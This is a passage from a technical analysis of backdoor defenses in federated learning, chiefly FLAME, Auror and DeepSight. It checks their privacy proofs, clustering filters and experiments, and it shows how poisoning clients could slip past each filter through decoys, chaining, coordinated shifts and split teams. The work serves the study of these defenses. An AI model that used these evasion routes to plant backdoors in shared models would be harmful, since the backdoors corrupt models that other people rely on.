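For IoT traffic, λε is 3.95, so δ is 1.25 · e^(−7.8), or about 0.0005. The last column of the table gives the smallest λ that could provide privacy at the stated ε, according to a result discussed below.

| Task | ε | λ | Implied δ | Smallest possible λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 3705 | 0.001 | 0.0013 | 0.0116 |
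| IoT traffic | 395 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0356 |
| Words | 4191 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0109 |

Even if FLAME met these values, the inequality would constrain almost nothing. The factor e^395 is about 10^171, so if honest training had one chance in 10^100 of producing a backdoored model, poisoned training could produce one every time without violating the inequality. For the other two tasks, the factor exceeds 10^1600.

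FLAME does not meet them either. Balle and Wang (2018) point out in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* that the classical formula holds only for ε below 1. They proved that at larger ε the noise must be at least Δ/√(2ε) for any δ of practical interest. If the sensitivity is S_t, as the FLAME proof assumes, FLAME's noise is 12 times too small for images, 11 times for words and 3.6 times for IoT traffic.

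Balle and Wang also give an exact test. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, Gaussian noise is (ε, δ)-private if and only if

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

For IoT traffic, Δ/2σ is 50 and εσ/Δ is 3.95. The first term is Φ(46) and the second is negligible, so the smallest permissible δ equals 1 to hundreds of decimal places. The same holds for the other two tasks. Any mechanism satisfies the guarantee when δ is 1, because no probability exceeds 1.

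This mistake was common. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists twelve earlier papers that used the classical formula at values where it fails.

### A lost factor of n

The last step of the proof contains a separate error. If all n clients have the same sensitivity S, then

(1/n²)(S² + … + S²) = (1/n²) · nS² = S²/n

The proof uses S² instead. Under the proof's own reasoning, the standard deviation should be λS_t/√n, which for 100 clients is a tenth of what FLAME adds. Larger sensitivities cannot close the gap, because two updates of length at most S_t differ by at most 2S_t, so the expression cannot exceed 4S_t²/n. The error may come from an intermediate line of the published derivation that has 1/n where it should have 1/n², since the replacement would be correct with 1/n. Nguyen and colleagues kept the same step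 in a later extended version of the paper.

This error makes FLAME add more noise than the argument requires, which helps remove backdoors but reduces accuracy somewhat. It also means that the noise protects more than the published ε values suggest if protection is measured, as Geyer and colleagues do, by how much one client can change the result. With L clients in the average, removing one clipped update from the sum changes the average by at most S_t/L. For IoT traffic with 60 clients, FLAME's noise is 0.6 times that amount, and the exact test gives ε ≈ 6 at δ = 0.001. For images, even with 100 clients in the average, ε is about 80.

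An ε of 6 gives some guarantee, but a weak one, since e^6 is about 400. It covers only one attacker in one round, and ε grows with more attackers and more rounds. The guarantee also assumes that a client cannot influence which other clients pass the filter, which is false for FLAME.

### Linear models and outliers

Nguyen and colleagues prove Theorem 2 only for linear models and rely on experiments for neural networks. They call a formal proof for neural networks an open problem.

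Even for linear models, the proof shows less than the theorem states. The angle θ is between a model and an input, while the filter measures angles between models. The paper defines sensitivity as a property of a procedure over pairs of datasets, so an individual poisoned model does not have one. The formula does establish that a model with very different weights can give very different outputs. In a linear model, a small change in the weights also gives a small change in the output, because the output can change by at most the length of the weight change times the length of the input. In a neural network, however, a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later layers.

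For the claim that noise removes backdoors in ordinary training, Nguyen and colleagues rely on Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*. Their theorem is about detecting outliers, a category in which they include poisoned training samples. A privately trained model should fit outliers badly, so that they stand out by their high loss. The theorem gives a lower bound on the gap in loss between outliers and normal data. With c outliers in the training data, this bound is at most

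T − 2(e^(cε) − 1)

where T measures how unusual the outliers are. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so T is at most 1, and the bound falls to zero or below once cε exceeds about 0.41. At ε = 395 it is useless even for a single outlier. The theorem also assumes that private training approaches the best possible model as the data grow. For neural networks Du and colleagues could check this only by experiment.

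Their experiments do support the general idea. They trained a network to reconstruct handwritten digits and mixed in letters as outliers. When letters made up 10% of the training images, clipping and noise together raised the score for detecting them from 72 to 97 (area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100). Too much noise kept the network from learning properly. But they added noise at every training step, while FLAME adds it once per round, after the clients finish training.

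### What a real guarantee would require

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, derived a guarantee that applies to neural networks as well. Suppose that the whole training process is (ε, δ)-private with respect to each client. For a given input, let F₁ be the model's expected confidence in its top class and F₂ its confidence in the runner-up. The prediction then stays the same for any number of attackers below

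K = (1/2ε) · ln[ (F₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F₂(e^ε − 1) + δ) ]

With confidences of 0.9 and 0.05 and a negligible δ, K is about 1.4/ε. Protecting the prediction against one attacker requires ε below 1.4, and against 40 attackers it requires ε below 0.036. At FLAME's ε = 395 and δ = 0.0005, K is about 0.5 even if the model gives its answer a confidence of 1, so the formula does not certify the prediction against even one attacker.

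Lowering ε enough greatly reduces accuracy when there are few clients. Geyer and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 100 clients and a total ε of 8. It reached 78% accuracy, compared with 97% without privacy protection, because training reached the ε limit after 11 rounds. With 10,000 clients, it reached 96%. Xie and colleagues found that too much noise can also weaken their guarantee, since it reduces the model's confidence. They also found that the model tolerates fewer attackers when clients' data differ more.

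Their guarantee covers changes to the training data but not a trigger added to the input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers both together. It combines noise during training with noise on the input and certifies image classifiers on two standard datasets. The guarantee holds only for limited changes to the data and the input, and the training is not federated.

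### How much noise FLAME needs in practice

Without the proof, FLAME's noise step is an empirical rule. FLAME multiplies the median update length by 0.001 or 0.01 and adds that much noise to each parameter, so the noise shrinks as the updates do. The only evidence on whether this noise removes backdoors is then experimental.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much noise is needed on IoT traffic with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. They added noise of three fixed sizes to the averaged model, either alone, after filtering, or after both filtering and clipping. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy followed by main-task accuracy.

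| σ | Noise only | After filtering | After filtering and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone removes the backdoor completely only at σ = 0.10, where main-task accuracy falls to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, σ = 0.01 is enough, and main-task accuracy is 100%. This is good evidence that noise alone is a poor defense and that combining it with filtering and clipping works much better.

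Nguyen and colleagues conclude that filtering and clipping both reduce the amount of noise needed, in line with Theorem 2. The table supports this only for filtering. With filtering on, backdoor accuracy is already zero at the smallest noise level, so clipping cannot lower it further.

The table also has no row for σ = 0, which would show whether any noise is necessary after filtering. In another of the paper's experiments, with the same dataset and the same numbers of honest and malicious clients, the filter let no poisoned models through. If it let none through here either, the average contained no poisoned model from that round, and the noise had little or nothing to remove.

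The accuracy figures are harder to explain. At σ = 0.01, filtering lowers main-task accuracy from 100% to 80.5%, and clipping brings it back to 100%, although the noise is the same in all three cases. Nguyen and colleagues do not discuss this drop.

An attack in which the poisoned models got past the filter provides better evidence that the later steps work. Against this attack, filtering alone left backdoor accuracy at 100%, and the full defense reduced it to 0%. The comparison does not separate the effect of noise from that of clipping.

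### Other clipping bounds and noise factors

Nguyen and colleagues also compared clipping bounds on IoT traffic. A fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to 0%. A fixed bound of 10 let backdoor accuracy reach 100% when at least 35% of a malicious client's data was poisoned. With the median as the bound, backdoor accuracy stayed at 0% and main-task accuracy stayed high. They also tried 0.5 and 1.5 times the median, and judged the median itself the best compromise. The two fixed bounds differ by a factor of 20, so the comparison mainly shows how badly a poorly chosen fixed bound can fail. A server without test data might well choose such a bound.

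On CIFAR-10, a simpler combination of k-means clustering, a fixed clipping bound of 1.0 and fixed noise of 0.01 left backdoor accuracy at 51.9% and main-task accuracy at 60.2%. FLAME achieved 0% and 89.9% in the same setting. The simpler version differs from FLAME in all three components, so the result does not show how much the adaptive bound or the adaptive noise contributes.

Finally, the FLAME paper varies the noise factor λ for images and IoT traffic. More noise lowered both backdoor accuracy and main-task accuracy, so λ has to suit the task, and the values used in the paper differ by a factor of ten. The paper says the server can set the privacy level, and with it λ, from the median size of the clients' datasets and the size of the model, but it gives no formula. The server also cannot tune λ by measuring backdoor accuracy, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

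## When honest clients form the largest dense cluster

FLAME's filter works only if the cluster it keeps is honest, but it assumes only that most clients are. Nguyen and colleagues infer that a cluster with more than half the clients will therefore be honest. The majority assumption alone does not guarantee this. If k of the n clients are malicious, a cluster of n/2 + 1 members is certain to contain only n/2 + 1 − k honest ones. With 200 clients and 80 attackers, that is 21 honest members out of 101.

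The cluster is entirely honest only if honest clients outnumber malicious ones in the round, honest models lie closer together than any majority group that includes attackers, and a gap separates the malicious models from the honest ones.

### Honest clients outnumber malicious ones in the round

The honest majority has to hold in the sample of clients that the server draws each round. Suppose there are N clients in total, M of them malicious, and the server draws n at random. The number X of malicious clients in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution,

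P(X = i) = C(M, i) · C(N − M, n − i) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the population is much larger than the sample, the binomial distribution with malicious share q = M/N is nearly the same:

P(X = i) ≈ C(n, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

With ten clients per round, FLAME's minimum cluster size is six. Five attackers are enough to break the condition, because only five honest clients remain, so any cluster of six must include an attacker. The table gives the chance of drawing five or more attackers.

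| Malicious share | Very large population | Population of 100 | Expected broken rounds in 500 (population of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16% | 0.07% | 0.3 |
| 20% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 13 |
| 30% | 15.0% | 13.8% | 69 |
| 40% | 36.7% | 36.1% | 181 |

Training usually takes hundreds of rounds, so even a small chance of breaking the condition in each round matters. If that chance is P and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one broken round in W rounds is 1 − (1 − P)^W. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) gives this formula. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the chance of at least one broken round is 92% over 100 rounds, and over 500 rounds a broken round is practically certain.

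A broken round defeats FLAME's filter and can also defeat its clipping. When at least six of the ten sampled clients are attackers, the median update length can be an attacker's, so the attackers can set the clipping bound. This happens in 0.4% of rounds with 20 attackers in the population of 100, and in 15% of rounds with 40. A backdoor can fade as honest clients continue training, but with 40 attackers they have little time to undo the damage before the next such round.

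Larger samples help a great deal when attackers are few. If the server draws 20 clients from the 100 instead of ten, the chance of a broken round falls from 2.5% to 0.06% with 20 attackers, but only from 36% to 22% with 40. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derived a sample size that keeps an honest majority in all T rounds, except with probability f:

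n ≥ ln(4T/f) / D + 2, where D = ½ · ln(1 / (4q(1 − q)))

For 500 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives 26 clients per round when 10% of clients are malicious, 57 when 20% are, and about 600 when 40% are. If the population is smaller than the number the formula gives, the server has to include every client. *Holdout SGD* (2020) contains a similar lemma for randomly chosen groups of clients that propose updates and vote on them.

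The formula somewhat overestimates how many clients the server must sample. Allouah and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten characters for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, about half the number the formula requires. The experiment used a different defense from FLAME, and the paper studies attacks that disrupt training in general, so the result does not show how many clients the server must sample to stop a backdoor.

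These calculations assume that honest and malicious clients are equally likely to take part. Phones are often offline, but an attacker can keep its devices available. If attackers make up 20% of a large population and are always available, while honest clients are available half the time, attackers make up a third of the available clients. The chance of five or more attackers in a sample of ten clients then rises from 3.3% to 21%.

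Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME with a varying number of clients, drawing between 60 and 90 per round from a population of 100 that included 25 attackers. Even a round of 60 that included all 25 attackers would have 35 honest clients, so honest clients were the majority in every round.

### Honest models lie closer together than any mixed majority

When honest clients outnumber attackers, FLAME raises its cut-off distance until some linked group contains a majority of clients, whether or not they are all honest. The first group to reach that size may be all honest or may include every attacker. The group with every attacker needs far fewer honest clients to reach it.

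| Clients | Attackers | Minimum cluster size | Honest clients an all-honest cluster needs | Honest clients a cluster with all attackers needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 11 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| 20 | 9 | 11 | 11 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| 100 | 20 | 51 | 51 of 80 | 31 of 80 |
| 100 | 40 | 51 | 51 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
| 200 | 80 | 101 | 101 of 120 | 21 of 120 |

At a 40% malicious share, the all-honest cluster must include about five sixths of the honest clients, many of them with fairly unusual data. The mixed cluster needs only about a sixth of the honest clients, which can be those closest to the attackers. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) used the same minimum cluster size in its own defense, which failed with nine attackers among 20 clients, although the defense's other components may have contributed to the failure.

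Non-IID data make the mixed cluster more likely, and a simple model shows why. Let honest client i send the update

uᵢ = s + vᵢ

where s is a part that all clients share, with length 1, and vᵢ is a part specific to the client's own data, with length bᵢ. Assume that each vᵢ is at right angles to s and to every other client's vᵢ. This is a simplification, but unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are in fact nearly at right angles. The cosine distance between two honest updates is then

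d(uᵢ, uⱼ) = 1 − 1 / √((1 + bᵢ²)(1 + bⱼ²))

Suppose every attacker sends s + w, where w has length c and is at right angles to s and to all the vᵢ. The attackers' updates are identical, so the distance between any two of them is zero. Their distance from honest client i follows the same formula, with c in place of bⱼ.

Suppose c is 0.5. If the honest clients' data are similar, with every bᵢ at 0.3, two honest updates are 0.08 apart and an attacker is 0.14 from each honest client, so the honest clients link up first. If the data are very different, with every bᵢ at 1, two honest updates are 0.50 apart but an attacker is only 0.37 from each of them. The attackers are now closer to every honest client than the honest clients are to each other, even though the attackers have not changed.

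If the lengths bᵢ vary from client to client, clients join the linked group in order of how far they deviate from s, and the attackers join as a block. For 200 clients and 80 attackers, let r be the number of honest clients that deviate less than the attackers do. FLAME then does one of the following:

- if r is at least 101, it keeps 101 honest clients and no attackers;
- if r is between 21 and 100, it keeps r honest clients and all 80 attackers;
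- if r is below 21, it keeps 21 honest clients and all 80 attackers.

So the attackers are kept out of the cluster only if they deviate more than 101 of the 120 honest clients do. The more the honest clients' data differ, the more an attacker can deviate and still join. The model's attackers are all identical, which is the worst case for FLAME. Attackers whose updates differed from one another in unrelated ways would join one at a time, like honest clients with unusual data.

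Honest clients may also fall into separate groups. Suppose 60 of the 120 honest clients write in one language and 60 in another. Neither group reaches 101 alone, so the two have to link to each other before either links to the attackers. If one group is closer to the 80 attackers than to the other group, FLAME keeps that group and the attackers, 140 clients in total, and rejects the other 60 honest clients.

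Other defenses face the same difficulty. Allouah and colleagues prove a bound on the training error that attackers can cause under a broad class of robust averaging rules. Part of this bound remains however long training continues, and that part grows with both the share of malicious clients and the differences between honest clients' data. Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, say that defenses that cluster model parameters, including FLAME, depend heavily on clients having similar data. FLAME's filter did not detect the poisoned models in the most uneven data splits that Nguyen and colleagues tested, although they claim that FLAME makes no specific assumption about the data.

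### A gap separates malicious models from honest ones

FLAME can select a looser group over even a compact honest majority because its clustering amounts to single linkage, in which a few intermediate points can join groups that are far apart. This is known as chaining, and HDBSCAN does nothing to prevent it with FLAME's setting of one neighbor.

Suppose two tight groups of client updates are 30 degrees apart. A cut-off of 10 degrees keeps them separate. If two more updates lie between them at 10-degree intervals, the same cut-off joins everything into one group, although the original updates have not changed. The two intermediate updates may well come from honest clients with unusual data.

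Chaining can also make FLAME select the wrong group. In an example with nine clients and a minimum cluster size of five, all the updates lie in one plane, so an angle describes each one.

| Client | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | honest | honest | honest | honest | honest | malicious | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| Angle | 0° | 1° | 2° | 3° | 9° | 14° | 19° | 24° | 29° |

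The angle between two clients averages 4 degrees among the five honest clients and 10 degrees among E and the four attackers. But connecting the honest clients requires a 6-degree link from D to E, while no link in the chain from E to I is longer than 5 degrees. The chain reaches five members first, so FLAME keeps E and all four attackers and rejects A, B, C and D. If E were at 7 degrees instead of 9, FLAME would keep exactly the five honest clients.

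Let h be the longest link needed to connect a majority using honest clients alone, and let g be the shortest distance from any member of that honest group to an attacker. Ties aside, FLAME's cluster in a given round is entirely honest if and only if g > h. In the example, h is 6 degrees and g is 5, so the cluster includes an attacker.

When the cut-off reaches h, the honest majority becomes connected. If g > h, no attacker can be linked to it, and no separate majority can exist, because two majorities always share a member. If g < h, either at least one attacker has joined by the time the honest majority is connected, or a mixed group has reached a majority earlier.

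If "closer together" refers to the longest link, the second and third conditions are the same inequality. They differ if it refers to the average distance, which is what most people would measure. A plot or table showing that honest models are closer on average to each other than to poisoned ones does not establish that g > h, because 51 honest clients in the group and 40 attackers form 2,040 honest–malicious pairs, and g depends only on the closest pair. How close the attackers are to each other also matters, since one attacker that links to the group brings in every other attacker within the cut-off distance of it.

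### Models close to honest ones may do little harm

Nguyen and colleagues intended the filter to remove only the poisoned models with the greatest impact, not to catch every attacker. A filter that tried to catch every poisoned model would also reject many more honest clients. By that standard, a poisoned model inside the cluster is a failure only if its backdoor survives the later steps.

An attacker has to give up some of a poisoned model's effect to keep it close to honest models. Clipping prevents the attacker from making up for this with a longer update, and averaging with honest clients weakens the backdoor further. In the model with 200 clients, attackers get past the filter only if at least 20 honest clients deviate from the shared direction more than the attackers do. The server already tolerates a lot of variation among honest clients, so it might tolerate this much from an attacker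 too. The full defense stopped the one attack mentioned earlier that got past the filter, which used 80 attackers among 200 clients.

The reply does not help when attackers outnumber honest clients in a round, because the filter can then keep high-impact models and the attackers also control the median length. When honest clients are the majority, the reply depends on whether closeness to honest models limits the harm, and there are two reasons to doubt that it does.

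Attackers can all push in the same direction, while honest clients' individual deviations point in different directions and largely cancel in the average. Suppose FLAME keeps 21 honest clients and 80 attackers. The average then contains 80/101, or 79%, of the attackers' common deviation w. The honest clients' individual deviations, each of length b, combine to a vector of length √21 · b/101, or about 0.05b. Even if each attacker deviates only as much as each honest client, the attackers' joint effect is about 17 times as large as the honest clients'.

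FLAME's noise is also small compared with such a shift. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, as in the example of very different data, the attackers move the average by 0.40 in the direction of w. The median update length is 1.41, so even at the larger of FLAME's two noise settings, the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.014. If the attackers repeat the shift over many rounds, its total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number, though honest training may counteract the shift in the meantime. Whether a shift of this size creates a working backdoor depends on the network and can't be determined from the geometry alone.

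The other reason is that a backdoor may be concentrated in a small part of the network. Abacha and colleagues argue that distances over the whole model dilute the backdoor's signal. If an honest and a malicious update have the same length in every layer, the cosine between them is the average of the layers' cosines, weighted by each layer's share of the squared length. Suppose the two updates are identical except in layers that account for 5% of the squared length, where they are at right angles. Their overall cosine distance is only 0.05. A small overall distance therefore limits how much the updates differ, but the part that differs may still contain the backdoor.

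Gai and colleagues use FLAME's minimum cluster size but concede that malicious models may remain in the cluster. To counter them, they retrain the averaged model on the server using CLIP, a model trained on images and text, rather than relying on noise.

To show that clipping and noise stop a backdoor that gets past the filter, an experiment has to report how many poisoned models the filter accepted. If the filter removed them all, the result shows nothing about the harm done by those that pass. The backdoor also has to work when the server uses the filter alone, because otherwise the attack may have been too weak. With clipping and noise switched on, backdoor accuracy should then fall to the level of an unattacked model, and main-task accuracy should not drop. Testing clipping and noise separately would show which one removes the backdoor.

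One such result is not enough, because the reply covers every model that can pass the filter. The experiment should vary the attack's strength and look for an intermediate range in which models pass and the backdoor survives. It should include rounds in which nearly half the clients are malicious, since a mixed cluster then needs the fewest honest members, and it should run long enough for small shifts to accumulate. It should also use strongly non-IID data, where the filter lets in the largest deviations. A single attack that passes the filter and keeps a high backdoor accuracy under the full defense would refute the reply for that setting.

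## Auror, DeepSight and FoolsGold

FLAME finds one cluster that contains most of the clients and flags everyone outside it as suspicious. This works badly when honest clients are scattered, and three other filters use different criteria. Auror compares clients one parameter at a time and removes those that repeatedly fall in the minority. DeepSight allows any number of clusters and estimates what kind of training data produced each one. FoolsGold flags the clients that are most similar to each other, which are the ones most likely to be in FLAME's majority cluster.

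### Auror: two clusters for each parameter

*AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) studies a training method similar to federated averaging. Each user computes gradients (the adjustments to the model that would reduce its error) on private data, adds random noise for privacy, and sends the result to a server. The paper assumes that fewer than half of the users are malicious, and that they can change their training data but not the training procedure.

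Auror assumes that poisoned data shift a small number of parameters strongly. On those parameters, honest users should send similar values and malicious users different ones. The filter works in four steps:

1. For each parameter, take the values that users sent during the first ten passes of training and divide the users into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm places two centers, assigns each user to the nearer one, moves each center to the mean of its users, and repeats until the assignment settles.
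2. Measure the distance between the two centers. If it exceeds a threshold α, the parameter is an indicative feature. Ignore all other parameters.
3. For each indicative feature, mark the users in the smaller cluster as suspicious.
4. Remove every user who is suspicious on more than half of the indicative features, and train the model without them.

Suppose 21 of 30 users send values near 0.001 for some parameter and nine send values near 0.031. The two cluster centers are 0.03 apart. Shen and colleagues set α to 0.02 for their digit classifier. The distance exceeds α, so this parameter counts as indicative and the nine users each get one mark against them. For traffic signs, they used an α of 0.0045.

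### Auror's experiments

Shen and colleagues divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) among 30 users. Each malicious user's dataset contained only images of one digit with a wrong label, such as 1s labeled as 3s. This attack is cruder than a backdoor with a rare trigger because it targets every image of that digit. In this example, backdoor accuracy is the share of all 1s that the model classifies as 3s.

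Without a defense, average backdoor accuracy across digit pairs rose from 65% with 10% malicious users to 96% with 30%. Main-task accuracy, which was 86% on clean data, fell by an average of 24 percentage points in the worst of these settings. Auror identified every malicious user at each level and brought backdoor accuracy below 5%. With 30% malicious users, its model was 3 points less accurate than the clean one. The loss was 1 point with 20%, and there was none with 10%.

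The traffic-sign experiment used 39,000 German road signs in 43 classes. With 30% malicious users, the undefended model misclassified 79% of bicycle-crossing signs as wild-animal signs and 61% of 20 km/h limit signs as 80 km/h signs. Auror again identified all the attackers. Backdoor accuracy for the bicycle signs fell to 2%, with no measurable loss of main-task accuracy.

When the attackers relabeled 7s as 8s, the filter selected 64 indicative features, all in the network's last layer. Two honest users were marked suspicious on three of these features, far below the 32 that the voting rule allows. The groups were easy to separate, but the attackers had trained only on poisoned images.

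Milder poisoning was harder to detect. When 20% of users were malicious and 14% of each one's data was poisoned, Auror detected none of them, and the model misread 34% of 5s as 3s. Shen and colleagues count this as a failed attack because the success rate is relatively low, but a similar error rate on road signs might be enough for an attacker.

### Does a fixed number of clusters lose honest clients?

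Nguyen and colleagues object to Auror partly because a defense that always forms two groups and discards the smaller one will throw out many honest clients when nobody attacks.

K-means always forms two clusters, but Auror ignores a parameter's clusters unless their centers are more than α apart. If no parameter passes that test, there are no indicative features and the server removes no clients. In this respect Auror is more lenient than FLAME, which rejects at least one client in almost every round.

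But the threshold helps only if it exceeds the normal variation among honest users. If honest values follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, k-means splits the curve near its middle, and the two centers end up about 1.6s apart. With α = 0.02, a standard deviation above 0.0125 is enough to make a parameter indicative without any attack. For the traffic signs, the limit is about 0.0028. If only one parameter crosses the threshold, it is the only indicative feature, so Auror treats everyone in its smaller cluster as suspicious and removes nearly half the users.

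Non-IID data make this more likely. The last layer has a separate set of parameters for each label, and clients with many kangaroo pictures will adjust the kangaroo parameters differently from clients with none. Shen and colleagues say that the right α depends on how the training data are distributed, which the server can't see, and they don't explain how to find it. Auror's design answers the objection in principle. The abstract on the conference page for *AUROR* states that accuracy is nearly unchanged without attacks, but every experiment on the defense in the paper includes at least one malicious user, so the experiments don't show whether the design works when there are none.

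### Several backdoors at once

Nguyen and colleagues also object that two clusters are too few when attackers pursue several goals. If two teams plant different backdoors, there are three groups of models, counting the honest one, so at least two groups must share a cluster. Nguyen and colleagues infer that some poisoned models will probably land among the honest ones.

The counting argument alone does not prove this, because the two poisoned groups could share one cluster and leave the honest group in the other. But an attacker can use decoys to influence the clustering. Suppose that on some parameter 20 honest clients send 0, seven backdoored clients send 0.03, and three decoys send 1. K-means minimizes the total squared distance to the cluster centers, so it separates the decoys from everyone else. The other 27 clients form the majority cluster, so the backdoored clients get no mark.

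*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) compared clustering methods on models that detect intrusions in IoT traffic. Of 25 malicious clients, five sent random models. K-means with two clusters isolated the random models and accepted the other 20 clients' poisoned models. HDBSCAN with ordinary settings separated all the groups. Limiting HDBSCAN to accept only one cluster, as FLAME does, stopped the attackers but also rejected many honest clients.

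Auror's threat model lets attackers alter only their data, which rules out decoys of this kind but still allows attackers to split into teams. Splitting exposes a weakness in the vote. Suppose three teams attack different labels, and each shifts a different 20 of the 60 indicative features. Each attacker is then in the smaller cluster for only a third of the features, and Auror removes a user only if that share exceeds one half. All three teams pass, even though k-means separated the right users on every parameter. Shen and colleagues tested only one attack goal at a time.

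### DeepSight: estimating what a client trained on

Rieger and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FLAME, built DeepSight's filter to keep honest clients with unusual data. As in FLAME, the filter targets strong backdoors and leaves weak ones to later steps. A strong backdoor requires many poisoned training examples, which usually carry the same label, such as the word "delicious". The filter is therefore designed to detect models trained on data with too few labels.

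The server cannot see the labels, but the last layer of a classifier has one output neuron for each, and training on a label changes its neuron most. DeepSight first computes the update energy of neuron i, where b is the neuron's bias (a constant that it adds to its input) and the w's are the weights of its incoming connections:

Eᵢ = |change in bᵢ| + sum over connections h of |change in wᵢₕ|

The normalized update energy, or NEUP, is the neuron's share of the squared total:

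Cᵢ = Eᵢ² / (E₁² + … + E_P²)

Here P is the number of labels. Multiplying the client update by a constant scales every energy by the same factor, so the NEUPs stay the same and an attacker gains nothing by scaling.

The number of threshold exceedings measures how varied the labels are. It counts the neurons whose NEUP is greater than

max(0.01, 1/P) · (the client's largest NEUP)

With five labels, a neuron counts if its NEUP exceeds a fifth of the largest one. Two invented clients show the effect:

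| Client | Energies | NEUPs | Threshold | Exceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.11, 0.20 | 0.06 | 5 |
| Malicious | 10, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 0.87, 0.08, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1 |

DeepSight labels a client suspicious if its count is at most half the median over all clients. If most clients in this example have a count of 5, the cut-off is 2.5 and the malicious client falls below it.

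Division differences, or DDifs, measure how a client's training changed the model's predictions. The server feeds 20,000 random inputs to the client's model and the global model. For each label, it divides the client model's probability by the global model's and averages these ratios over the inputs. Random inputs are enough because training heavily on "delicious" makes the model more likely to predict that word after almost anything.

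### Combining six clusterings

Labels based only on the exceedings count would often be wrong, so DeepSight also groups clients that seem to have trained on similar data. It runs HDBSCAN five times, once on the NEUPs, once on cosine distances, and three times on DDifs computed from different random inputs. For the cosine distances, DeepSight subtracts the global model's last-layer biases from each client's and compares the results. FLAME's pseudocode does not subtract the global model.

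Each run gives every pair of clients a distance of 0 if they share a cluster and 1 if they do not. DeepSight averages the three DDif results into one, then averages that with the other two:

distance = (cosine result + NEUP result + mean DDif result) / 3

If two clients share a cluster in every run except one of the DDif runs, their distance is (0 + 0 + 1/3)/3, or about 0.11. A sixth run of HDBSCAN on these combined distances produces the final clusters.

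The server then accepts a whole cluster if fewer than a third of its members are suspicious, and otherwise rejects all of it. Rieger and colleagues chose a third rather than half because the exceedings count is more likely to miss a poisoned model than to flag a benign one. *Venomancer* (2024), a paper on a newer backdoor attack, uses the same threshold and the same number of random inputs in its tests of DeepSight.

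The DeepSight pseudocode does not define the distance between HDBSCAN's outliers, so a reimplementation has to choose one. Because the hdbscan library labels every outlier −1, code that only compares labels would treat unrelated outliers as one cluster.

After filtering, DeepSight clips the updates at the median length, as FLAME does, and averages them without adding noise. In the last round it averages each cluster separately, including the rejected ones, and sends each client the model of its own cluster. A backdoor that survived filtering and clipping would mainly reach the attackers.

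### What DeepSight requires instead of one honest cluster

When 120 honest clients are split evenly between two languages, FLAME can keep one language group together with 80 attackers. DeepSight can put the three groups in separate clusters and judge each by its share of suspicious-looking clients. If five clients in each language group look suspicious, that share is 8% and the server accepts both groups. It rejects the attackers' cluster if 70 of the 80 look suspicious, a share of 88%. A cluster doesn't need to contain a majority of all clients to be accepted, so honest clients can form however many clusters their data produce.

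DeepSight still needs an honest majority, because the cut-off for suspicion depends on the median count. It also needs attackers to train on fewer labels than typical honest clients do. By this measure, an honest client with narrow data looks the same as an attacker. If every client's data are equally narrow, the median falls and no client looks suspicious. Problems should arise when most clients have many labels and a few honest ones have only one or two, because the server will reject those few if they form their own cluster.

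DeepSight also needs reasonably pure clusters, because the server rejects a whole cluster if DeepSight recognizes at least one third of its clients as attackers. A cluster of 20 honest clients and nine attackers passes even if DeepSight recognizes all nine, since 9/29 is 31%. If there is a tenth attacker and DeepSight recognizes all ten, the share reaches one third and the server rejects all 30 clients, including the 20 honest ones.

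### DeepSight's experiments

Rieger and colleagues tested DeepSight mostly on IoT traffic, where the attacker wants the model to accept traffic from Mirai, malware that takes over household devices. Across 24 types of device, average backdoor accuracy was 85.8% without a defense and 0% with DeepSight, while average main-task accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.5%. The attack failed on three of the device types even without a defense. Main-task accuracy fell much more for some devices, including one brand of light bulb, for which it dropped from 100% to 83.7%.

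Another experiment separates the effects of filtering and clipping. The attackers tried to hide several kinds of Mirai traffic at once, with the number ranging from one to 13. Hiding more kinds makes their training data more varied. The figures are backdoor accuracies after ten rounds, averaged over nine types of device.

| Kinds of traffic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 80.3% | 48.2% | 41.7% | 43.9% |
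| Clipping only | 87.5% | 56.2% | 31.2% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| Filtering only | 0% | 7.4% | 41.5% | 30.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

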